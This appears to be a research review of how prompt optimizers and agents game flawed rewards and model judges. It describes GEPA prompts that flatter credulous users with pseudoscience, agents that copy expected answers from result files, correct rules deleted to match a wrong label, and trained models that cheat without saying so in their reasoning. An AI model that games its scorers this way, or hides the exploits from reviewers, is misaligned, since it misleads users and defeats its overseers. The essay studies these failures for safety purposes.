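Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge shared the same blind spots, so the edits moved toward text that both wrongly rated as good. One of their own results counts against this, because a fresh copy of the judge, without the conversation history, gave scores close to the human ones. If the essays alone had caused the inflated scores, the copy should have scored them too high as well. The history seems to have mattered more, since the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds and not statistically significant when the numbers differed. Perhaps the judge raised its scores when the essays followed its advice. These are old models, but the result is a good reason to have a fresh judge score the final answer.

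### Which arrangement is closer to pursuing its metric

In the changed-scorer example, best-of-16 behaves much more as if it were pursuing its metric than the frozen tuned module does. On the signed version of MacDermott and colleagues' measure, best-of-16 with the untuned prompt scores 0.56 toward the new metric, while the frozen tuned module scores −0.69, the lowest possible value. Best-of-16 is also an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches for the answer with the highest score.

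But this is true only of the whole system, including the scorer. The model inside best-of-n writes its drafts without seeing any scores. The goal is in the scorer, a separate component that a developer can read, replace or switch off. The search is also narrow, because it can only compare finished drafts and cannot plan a way to influence the scorer.

When a system revises its work repeatedly, information about the score enters the model's reasoning during the task, which never happened to the task model in OPRO. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the model writing the essay received the judge's scores and changed the essay in response. The ARC-AGI-3 agents went further, using feedback from the game to decide which tools to build next. Of these arrangements, an agent of this last kind, with broad access to its environment, seems the most likely to look for ways around the task. The games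 offered little opportunity for that, because the task was to make progress in the game.

A frozen prompt is less goal-directed than a search on each new question, but it can do longer-lasting damage. An exploit that best-of-n finds affects one answer, and the search has to find it again for the next question. If offline tuning writes the exploit into a prompt, the pipeline will use it on every question until someone edits the prompt. Wahi notes that an exploit can last even longer if a developer trains a model on the selected answers, because it then becomes part of the weights.

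## An experiment with rewards that could be exploited

Tuning can write an exploit into a prompt, where it stays until someone edits it, but anyone can read it. Reinforcement learning stores what it learns in a model's weights, which nobody can read directly. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested how much this difference helps people find exploits. They set up three tasks with deliberately flawed metrics, which they call rewards, and used both GEPA and reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Then they looked for a description of the exploit in GEPA's prompts and in the trained models' written reasoning.

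Reading a model's reasoning is a popular way to catch it gaming a reward, but it doesn't always work. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and others may write reasoning that people can't follow. A model can also leave out a decision that takes no planning, such as flattering a user. Cheating on a coding task takes several steps, so it usually leaves traces in the reasoning. Even clear reasoning covers only the tasks that have come up so far, and a developer can't remove an exploit by editing it. A tuned prompt is a single document that covers every task, and a developer can delete part of it.

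### Three flawed rewards

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a fake script that seems to grade the model against that answer. The reward function pays for following the hint where there is one, and for the correct answer elsewhere. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions correctly. Leaving aside mistakes that happen to match a hint, it would score as follows:

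| Behavior | Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all hints | 40% | 80% |
| Follows half of the hints | 65% | 60% |
| Follows every hint | 90% | 40% |

An optimizer that works from the reward will prefer the last of these, although it gets half as many questions right as the first.

In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, such as that their tiles are tracking them. Each user comes with "memories" of past conversations, which indicate whether the user follows AI advice without checking it. The reward function rewards agreeing with trusting users but not with skeptical ones, so a model scores higher if it treats users differently depending on how easily they believe it. Biddulph and Carroll meant this to represent training on feedback from real users, which can teach a model to flatter.

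In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticizes its own chain. A judge model reads both the chain and the criticism, and may reject a link if the model admits a flaw in it. The model therefore gets a higher reward by insisting that its work is sound.

### Where the exploit appears in writing

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning across a range of exploitation rates. They checked whether the GEPA prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' reasoning mentioned it. In all three settings, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, while trained models with similar exploitation rates mentioned it less consistently.

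The difference was especially clear in Targeted Sycophancy. The trained models only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, and very rarely mentioned treating users differently depending on their trust. With GEPA, both the prompt and the model's reasoning explained the strategy.

The comparison favors prompts in two ways. A strategy has to appear only once in a prompt, but it has to appear again in each new piece of a trained model's reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that need no reasoning, because they expected the difference to be largest there. The results are good evidence for quick decisions in conversation, but the advantage of prompts could be much smaller in programming, where cheating takes planning.

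Other experiments confirm that a trained model's reasoning is an unreliable record of what it is doing. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model was trained with a KL penalty, which keeps it close to the original model. It learned to exploit its reward while claiming in its reasoning to be solving the problem. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, GPT-OSS and Kimi both learned to cheat, but only GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first.

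### A stated aim and a fixed procedure

One of GEPA's prompts for Targeted Sycophancy opens by telling the model to achieve "Expert" performance and "maximize reward". What follows is a procedure:

1. Look through the user's memories. People who consult doctors or lawyers, check facts or follow regulations are skeptics. People who act on advice without review, or refuse outside opinions, are believers.
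2. Tell skeptics that there is no scientific evidence for their suspicion, and cite psychology, stress and fatigue. Tell believers that credible evidence supports it, and cite covert surveillance and quantum mechanics.
3. Recommend something that fits, such as therapy for a skeptic and encryption or shielding for a believer.

The prompt also has rules of style, including heavy use of bold type, and a sample reply for each kind of user.

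The tuning tasks can't distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that just follows the procedure in this prompt. The task model receives no scores, and the prompt describes what earns reward only through these steps. A model pursuing reward could therefore do no better than carry them out, so both models would behave the same way.

The word "reward" probably came from the optimizer model, which had the reward for every example. In some runs, GEPA also received sample answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and "expert" may refer to these.

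The best evidence comes from a shortened version of the same prompt, which Biddulph and Carroll produced with an automatic method for removing the parts that don't contribute to reward. The shortened version keeps the signs for telling users apart, the two kinds of reply and the matching advice. It drops the sentence about maximizing reward, the style rules and the sample replies. If that sentence had led the model to look for further ways to score, removing it should have lowered the reward.

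This suggests that the procedure produced the exploitation and the stated aim added little or nothing. If so, the prompt is a fixed exploit whose rule depends on the user and not on the scorer. However, this is only one prompt, and the test doesn't show that the stated aim can't affect the model's behavior, because the model had a complete procedure and didn't need to work out what would earn reward.

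Something similar may be true of models that learn to exploit rewards through their weights. The models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also cheated in a chess test that was not part of their training, so they had learned more than task-specific tricks. But they generally didn't try very hard, and they sometimes passed up shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers, which a model that consistently pursued reward would have taken. The researchers conclude that training gave the models a wide set of exploits but only a weak drive to use them.

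### Deleting the exploit

Because the strategy is in the prompt, one can delete it and see what changes. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization, and they had a language model remove only the instructions that described the exploit. In general, the reward fell, exploitation became less common, and the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted, rose. For example, in the invented scores for Hinted MMLU, if a deletion stops the model from following hints, its reward drops from 90% to 40% while its correct answers rise from 40% to 80%.

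Deleting text from a prompt is a stronger test than reading it, because deletion shows whether the text affects the behavior. A prompt can contain sentences that have no effect, such as the style rules that the shortened version omits.

Even so, deleting the instructions can't show whether the task model was following a rule or pursuing reward. A model pursuing reward would also stop exploiting the reward function, because the deleted instructions were its only information about what that function rewarded.

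Biddulph and Carroll conclude that deletion preserves the legitimate gains from tuning. The rise in true reward alone does not prove this, since stopping an exploit raises true reward even if the edited prompt contains nothing useful. Measuring the remaining gains requires comparing the edited prompt with the starting prompt. The remaining instructions may also be rather crude. Their illustrative edit of the shortened sycophancy prompt kept only the reply for skeptics and a line about professional-sounding advice, so the model would tell every user that there was no scientific evidence. That suits a setting where users' ideas are false or speculative, but it would be a bad rule for someone with a well-founded worry.

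Some exploitation also survived. In a few cases, the editing model removed the main description of the exploit but left "remnants" that still led the task model to it:

- Examples of the exploit can teach it without any explanation.
- In the hinted questions, one remnant described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". With this line in the prompt, the model copied the answer from the fake script more often.
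- In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

The line about the grading script comes closer to score-seeking than the full procedure does. It doesn't tell the model to copy the answer, so the model had to connect the idea of a grader to the answer the grader would accept. But the model may have treated the script as a reliable source, like a textbook. One could test this by adding a note that the script contains the wrong answer but will still decide the score. The model should then stop copying the answer if it was relying on the script as a source, and continue if it was score-seeking.

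Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably spot such remnants, because each tuning run produces a single prompt to inspect. But Wahi argues that reviewing a change to a prompt can't replace testing the changed system, because a reasonable-looking line can still have unexpected effects. The remnants support Wahi's view, since a request for technical vocabulary looks like a matter of style until one reads the replies it produces.

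### A test that would separate the aim from the procedure

The missing experiment would keep the stated aim, remove the procedure and change the reward. Each task could include a note that the reward function now rewards agreeing with skeptical users and correcting trusting ones. This would be a better change than rewarding honesty, because a model might start giving honest answers for reasons unrelated to reward, but it has little reason other than reward to start agreeing with skeptics.

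| Prompt | If the model follows the procedure | If the stated aim makes it pursue reward |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and procedure | It still agrees with trusting users | It switches to agreeing with skeptics |
| Procedure only | It still agrees with trusting users | It still agrees with trusting users |
| Aim only | It behaves as it does with the starting prompt | It switches to agreeing with skeptics |
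| Starting prompt | The note may have some effect | The note may have some effect |

The starting prompt is the baseline, because an untuned model might also act on the note. Suppose the note makes the model agree with 10% of skeptics under the starting prompt. If the prompt with only the aim raises this rate to 12%, the aim has almost no effect. If it raises the rate to 60%, one sentence is enough to make the model work toward whatever it believes the reward to be.

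A harder version of the experiment would leave out the note and show the model a few earlier replies with their new scores. The model would then have to work out what the reward function scores highly, rather than just follow an instruction.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses part of this design. Its agents could not see the label marking what was unsafe, and GEPA's feedback did not include it. GEPA still wrote prompts that used other signals, including rank, to predict the label. The researchers then froze the tuned programs and ran them with the link between rank and the label in its original form, balanced, and reversed. Reversing the link can show whether a program depends on a rule that no longer holds, but it changes the facts behind the rule, not the reward.

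### What a clean prompt does not rule out

A model may use an exploit that its prompt doesn't mention. Tuning adds instructions only where they raise the score, so a habit the model already has need not appear in the prompt. An early version of Word Chain had this problem. Its instructions were to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each link was, but the model often wrote no criticism, even before tuning. Biddulph and Carroll had to ask the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid before they could measure what tuning added.

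The optimizer may also fail to find an exploit that exists. In two of the three settings, no GEPA prompt reached the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of six ordinary benchmarks. GEPA may have fallen short here because some strategies are hard to put into words, or because it changes prompts in a few large steps while reinforcement learning makes many small changes.

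GEPA sometimes fails to find a better prompt than the one it started with. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. The metric compared each of the model's responses with a human response to the same prompt, and gave 1 if both endorsed the action or neither did. GEPA had 1,000 training prompts, another 1,000 for validation and about 8,000 metric calls, but never proposed an instruction that beat the original. The tuned system was therefore identical to the untuned one, and reading its prompt would have revealed nothing about what the metric rewards.

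Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap between GEPA and reinforcement learning by giving GEPA example answers from a teacher, a model trained on the same task by reinforcement learning. GEPA's prompts then earned higher rewards, even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning. The method could therefore help explain a trained model whose reasoning is missing or misleading, by finding a readable prompt that reproduces part of its behavior.

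The researchers also suggest tuning a prompt to look for flaws in a reward function before anyone trains a model on it. In Word Chain, for example, if the tuned prompt recommended confident self-praise, the developers would know to remove that commentary before the judge reads the answer. A prompt can also reveal ordinary features of a reward function. Many of GEPA's sycophancy prompts recommended sending skeptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward function for these users included a criterion for suggesting that they talk to a human.

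### Exploits found by changing the weights

If reinforcement learning finds exploits that prompt search misses, prompt search will reveal only some of a reward function's flaws. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with searches that left the weights unchanged in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated systems of rules. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes, 20 are invented, and 20 move the invented ones to fictional worlds.

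The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote strategies for scoring well, without being asked to find loopholes. In the methods that ran over several rounds, a new rule closed each loophole the model exploited. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of attempts.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
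|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, and 91% of its strategies there matched a known loophole, compared with 79–84% for the other methods. It had no lead on the other two sets. Liu and colleagues explain that those sets mostly contain one planted kind of loophole, which any method can find early, while a search that keeps adapting does better on real regulations.

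The study also reports a far larger difference in a single example about social-media engagement, where reinforcement learning reached 25 times the best score of repeated prompting. Wahi warns against treating that figure as a general measure of how much more weight training can exploit rewards. The study did not include GEPA, so it doesn't show how GEPA would compare.

What the trained models learned carried over to new rules. After training on the real regulations, the best saved version of the model found over 15 percentage points more loopholes in each of the other two sets than a model trained directly on that set. This looks more like a general skill at finding loopholes than memorized exploits. GEPA's sycophancy procedure, by contrast, would not help with a tax rule. However, every prompt included the scoring criteria, so the model's task was to score well. The result doesn't show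 that it would pursue a score that nobody had mentioned.

Liu and colleagues also asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, and it flagged only 37% of them. A language model that edits exploits out of a tuned prompt, as in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment, might similarly fail to recognize some of them.

### Suggestions from readers

Readers of Biddulph and Carroll's post on the forum LessWrong proposed several extensions. One reader suggested repeating GEPA with different random seeds to see whether the prompts converge. If ten runs all produced a rule about trusting users, that would be stronger evidence about the reward function than if the rule appeared once. The same reader suggested looking for what the prompt fails to capture by comparing the activations of the trained model with those of the prompted one and analyzing the difference with interpretability tools.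 Developers could then add anything important they found to the prompt and run GEPA again. Biddulph replied that he would like to try such research.

Another reader noted a similarity to imitative generalization, a proposal for AI systems to learn by finding written knowledge that people can use and check. A third worried about the cost of processing a long prompt for every request, and suggested removing the exploits and then training the prompt's effects into the weights. That would make the system cheaper to run, but any remnants of the exploits that the editing missed would also be trained into the weights, where a developer could no longer delete them.

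The discussion also raised a familiar worry that a model trained to look harmless to an interpretability tool may learn to hide its behavior from the tool instead of changing it. The reader who raised this thought prompt tuning avoids the problem, because the optimizer gains by writing instructions that the task model can understand. This is right for a single search followed by a single edit, but deleting exploits during the search and keeping whichever edited prompts still scored best would be less safe. The editor would remove the exploits it recognized, which would give an advantage to prompts whose exploits were remnants. After enough rounds, selection could favor prompts that look clean and still exploit the reward, even if no model had tried to hide anything.

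## A production system that tuned prompts against a model judge

Biddulph and Carroll planted the flaws in their reward functions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes flaws that arose by accident during several months of tuning prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment.

The work covered ten suites of test cases. Nine consist of legal and commercial documents, with 9 to 100 cases each. In the compliance suites, each case tests whether the agent classified a clause correctly, quoted the right passage, and gave reasons that match a human reviewer's. A model judge decides whether the reasons match. The tenth suite has 54 directories of code, and the pipeline being tuned is itself a model judge that rates code from 1 to 5. The metric is the average distance between its ratings and a set of reference ratings.

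This is one author's account of a private system that nobody else can rerun. Each pass rate comes from a single run, and most suites have fewer than 20 cases, so one case can move a score by more than five points. All the models belong to one family. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the code directories, and a model calibrated against their ratings labelled the other 39. Wahi came across the failures while doing other work, so they are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often.

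### A placeholder beats the rubric

In an early version of the code-rating loop, the optimizer model returned a prompt that replaced the whole scoring rubric with the text "[...Core Rubrics...]". Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose and left out the rating fields. The program that read its output found no ratings, so it silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection step chose the broken prompt.

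A constant rating can beat a useful judge on this metric. Suppose engineers rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the directories correctly but rates each one point too high, so its average error is 1. Rating everything 3 gives an average error of only 0.5 but no information about which code is better.

The placeholder looks like the shorthand that language models use for unchanged text, so the deletion may have been accidental. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but also lists it among 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed. Either way, selecting by score alone would have kept the change.

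Dropbox had a related problem when it used DSPy to tune a judge of search relevance, a project it describes in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*. According to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, some candidate prompts changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3, and others copied usernames and phrases from the training examples. The team added rules against both.

### Copying the judge's vocabulary

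In the compliance suites, the model judge compared an agent's reasons with a single reference explanation and gave heavy weight to standard terms. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent said the contractor could not control and deliver the target, while the reviewer said it belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because an expected phrase was missing.

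The optimizer then changed an agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording. The unchanged precision supports this only indirectly, because an agent could explain its findings better without finding more defects. Some of the failed explanations, like the one about the revenue target, may also have been sound all along. The two percentages may cover different cases. The largest compliance suite has 19 cases, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15 cases.

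### Deleting rules that were right

The third failure began with a program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels. If a particular string was missing from the feedback, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires, but the program labelled it compliant.

The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. To fix this apparent error, the optimizer removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's output then matched the label, which raised its score even though it had become worse at the task.

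Wahi describes an acceptance rule that keeps a change if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. If no other case tests the tax rules, deleting them makes one more case pass. If one other case tests them and is labelled correctly, the deletion makes one case pass and another fail, so the loop still keeps it. Two other correctly labelled cases would block the change, but a suite of fewer than 20 cases may not have two for every rule.

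Wrong labels made little difference for Melcer and colleagues, whose prompts mostly contained general advice that suits almost any set of labels. A compliance prompt contains specific rules, and a wrong label can directly contradict one of them.

### Proposing changes and keeping the best is enough

Each of these changes could have come from carelessness or an honest attempt to improve the prompt, so the failures can be explained without assuming that the model was trying to raise the score.

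| Change | A possible innocent origin | Why the loop kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of rubric | Shorthand for unchanged text | The default rating of 3 was closer to the reference ratings |
| Preamble of standard terms | An attempt to make explanations more precise | The judge rewarded those terms |
| No tax rules | An attempt to correct an apparent false alarm | The answers now matched a wrong label |

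The tuned pipelines did not have to be aiming for a high score either. The compliance agent used the preamble because its prompt required it, so this is a fixed exploit. The agent without tax rules had lost correct instructions from its prompt.

In the later framework paper, Wahi argues that an optimizer can exploit a scorer's mistakes simply by keeping high-scoring outputs, even if it has no representation of those mistakes. Even if only 2% of proposed edits happen to suit a flaw in the scorer, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Wahi's production runs had about 50 rounds in total.

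Gozel (2026) ran a controlled search of this kind in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in 12 batches of eight, and the best two from each batch became the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the program using the recommended settings of a popular evaluation package. Hidden tests, which did not affect the search, measured whether the programs were correct.

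One task was to merge number intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks.

Selection probably contributed less here than those numbers suggest. The gap between score and correctness appeared in the first batch, so the writing model must have made the mistake often from the start. The judge, Opus 4.8, was prone to it too, since it solved the task correctly in only one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and as judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, found no gaming on two of the four tasks, because the programs were correct from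 the first round.

### Could the optimizer model have aimed at the judge?

An innocent explanation can be sufficient and still be wrong. A capable optimizer model that learns what a judge rewards could write prompts for the judge on purpose, and Wahi's system gives it a way to learn this. A separate model reads the failed cases and the judge's verdicts, then passes a diagnosis to the optimizer. If the verdicts cite a missing phrase, the diagnosis will probably mention it.

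Wahi gives two accounts of the vocabulary case. In one, the optimizer "observed" that the judge relied on certain keywords. In the other, nothing in the history of changes pointed to the keywords, and optimization pressure led to them. The optimizer model's reasoning for that edit might show which account is correct, but Wahi does not quote it.

A reviewer model also checks each edit before the loop tests it. If it rejects an edit, the optimizer model receives the objections and can revise the edit, with at most three attempts. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at passing review, but did not measure which happens.

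The evidence about the agents is clearer. In early runs, they could open files, and their folders held results from earlier evaluations. One agent that found its task ambiguous searched its folder, read the expected answer in a results file, and wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." Runs with this access scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without it. They even passed a faulty case whose expected answer listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation.

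Unclear instructions are a weak excuse for consulting the file in the case of the full stop, which no sensible reading of a contract would flag. The agents chose the key's answer over their own analysis, as a pipeline optimized for its score would. But Wahi presents no evidence that tuning caused this, and an untuned agent with the same files might have done it too.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes gaming as a frequent failure. It calls the exploits "particularly ingenious" because a language model writes the changes. One user's search produced a new type of list in which "length" had a different meaning. Such an edit is unlikely to be accidental, so the optimizer model probably used what it knew about how the scorer measured length, though the evolved program needed no such knowledge.

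### How PrefPO measured gaming

*PrefPO* looked for gaming in prompts for 148 writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4o had failed each task at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-5 rewrote each task's prompt using either TextGrad or the paper's own method, PrefPO, which compares the outputs of two prompts and revises the losing one. All 20 new answers met the requirements on 84.5% of tasks with TextGrad and 82.4% with PrefPO.

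GPT-4.1 then read each tuned prompt alongside the requirements and voted three times on whether the prompt gamed them. It was told to count as gaming any added restriction on structure or format that affected the requirements, such as a 150-word limit when the requirement was fewer than 200 words. By majority vote, it flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts and 37.2% of PrefPO's.

The harm is to qualities that the program doesn't check, and much of this is not metric gaming in the usual sense. A text of 150 words does stay under 200, and a careful writer might leave the same margin. But one task asked for a poem about two people in a coffee shop, ending with a particular sentence, and TextGrad's 4,002-character prompt for it banned apostrophes, contractions and accented letters throughout the poem.

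The same prompt contains a checking procedure, partly written as code, that compares the end of the poem with the required sentence. The prompt instructs the task model to write the poem again if any check fails. The optimizer model evidently wrote this procedure to suit an automatic check. The repeated attempts are a small search for a poem that would pass, and the search is still aimed at the user's own requirement.

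Access to the criteria cannot fully explain why GPT-4.1 flagged TextGrad's prompts so often. PrefPO's optimizer model also received the criteria, as part of the entire conversation of the model that compared the outputs, but GPT-4.1 flagged PrefPO's prompts less than half as often.

### How far to trust the flags

No person checked GPT-4.1's verdicts on gaming. The three votes were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, but they came from the same model with the same instructions, so their agreement is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. GPT-4.1 also wrote an alternative version of each original prompt to start PrefPO's search, so some of the prompts it judged were derived from its own text.

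It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts. One flagged prompt asked for business ideas for developing regions and added that the answer should be in English. *PrefPO* therefore recommends comparing the rates instead of relying on their absolute values.

Even the comparison is uncertain, because TextGrad's prompts were much longer. GPT-4.1 had to examine every line, and one extra restriction was enough for it to flag a prompt. If each stretch of text as long as the original prompt independently had a 12.8% chance of triggering a flag, a prompt L times as long would trigger one with probability 1 − 0.872ᴸ. The table compares this rough prediction with the results, including results for a PrefPO version that asks for minimal changes.

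| Prompts | Average length, relative to original | Flagged | Predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 2.2 | 31% | 26% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 37.2% | 47% |
| TextGrad | 14.7 | 85.8% | 87% |

Prompt length alone comes close to predicting the flag rates, so the flags are only weak evidence that TextGrad games the criteria more than PrefPO does for the same amount of text. This doesn't rule out gaming by TextGrad, since added restrictions are one reason its prompts are so long.

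GPT-4.1 at least had the easier kind of check to do, since an added restriction is visible in the text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), model judges compared clinical notes with consultation transcripts. They scored a flawed note below its correct version 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% of the time when something was missing (chance is 50%). An agent without its tax rules fails by leaving things out, which such judges would be more likely to miss.

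Adding more judges may not help much. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on the verdicts of a model judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, and a panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. The experiment trained model weights rather than prompts, but a tuned prompt could exploit the same weaknesses that the judges share.

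Wahi's remedy is to prevent the agents from accessing result files, let fixed checks overrule any model's approval, and add cases that no honest agent can pass. If a test suite is large enough, the system also holds some cases back from tuning, but held-back cases scored by the same judge and with the same faulty labels would not reveal the copied vocabulary or the deleted rules.
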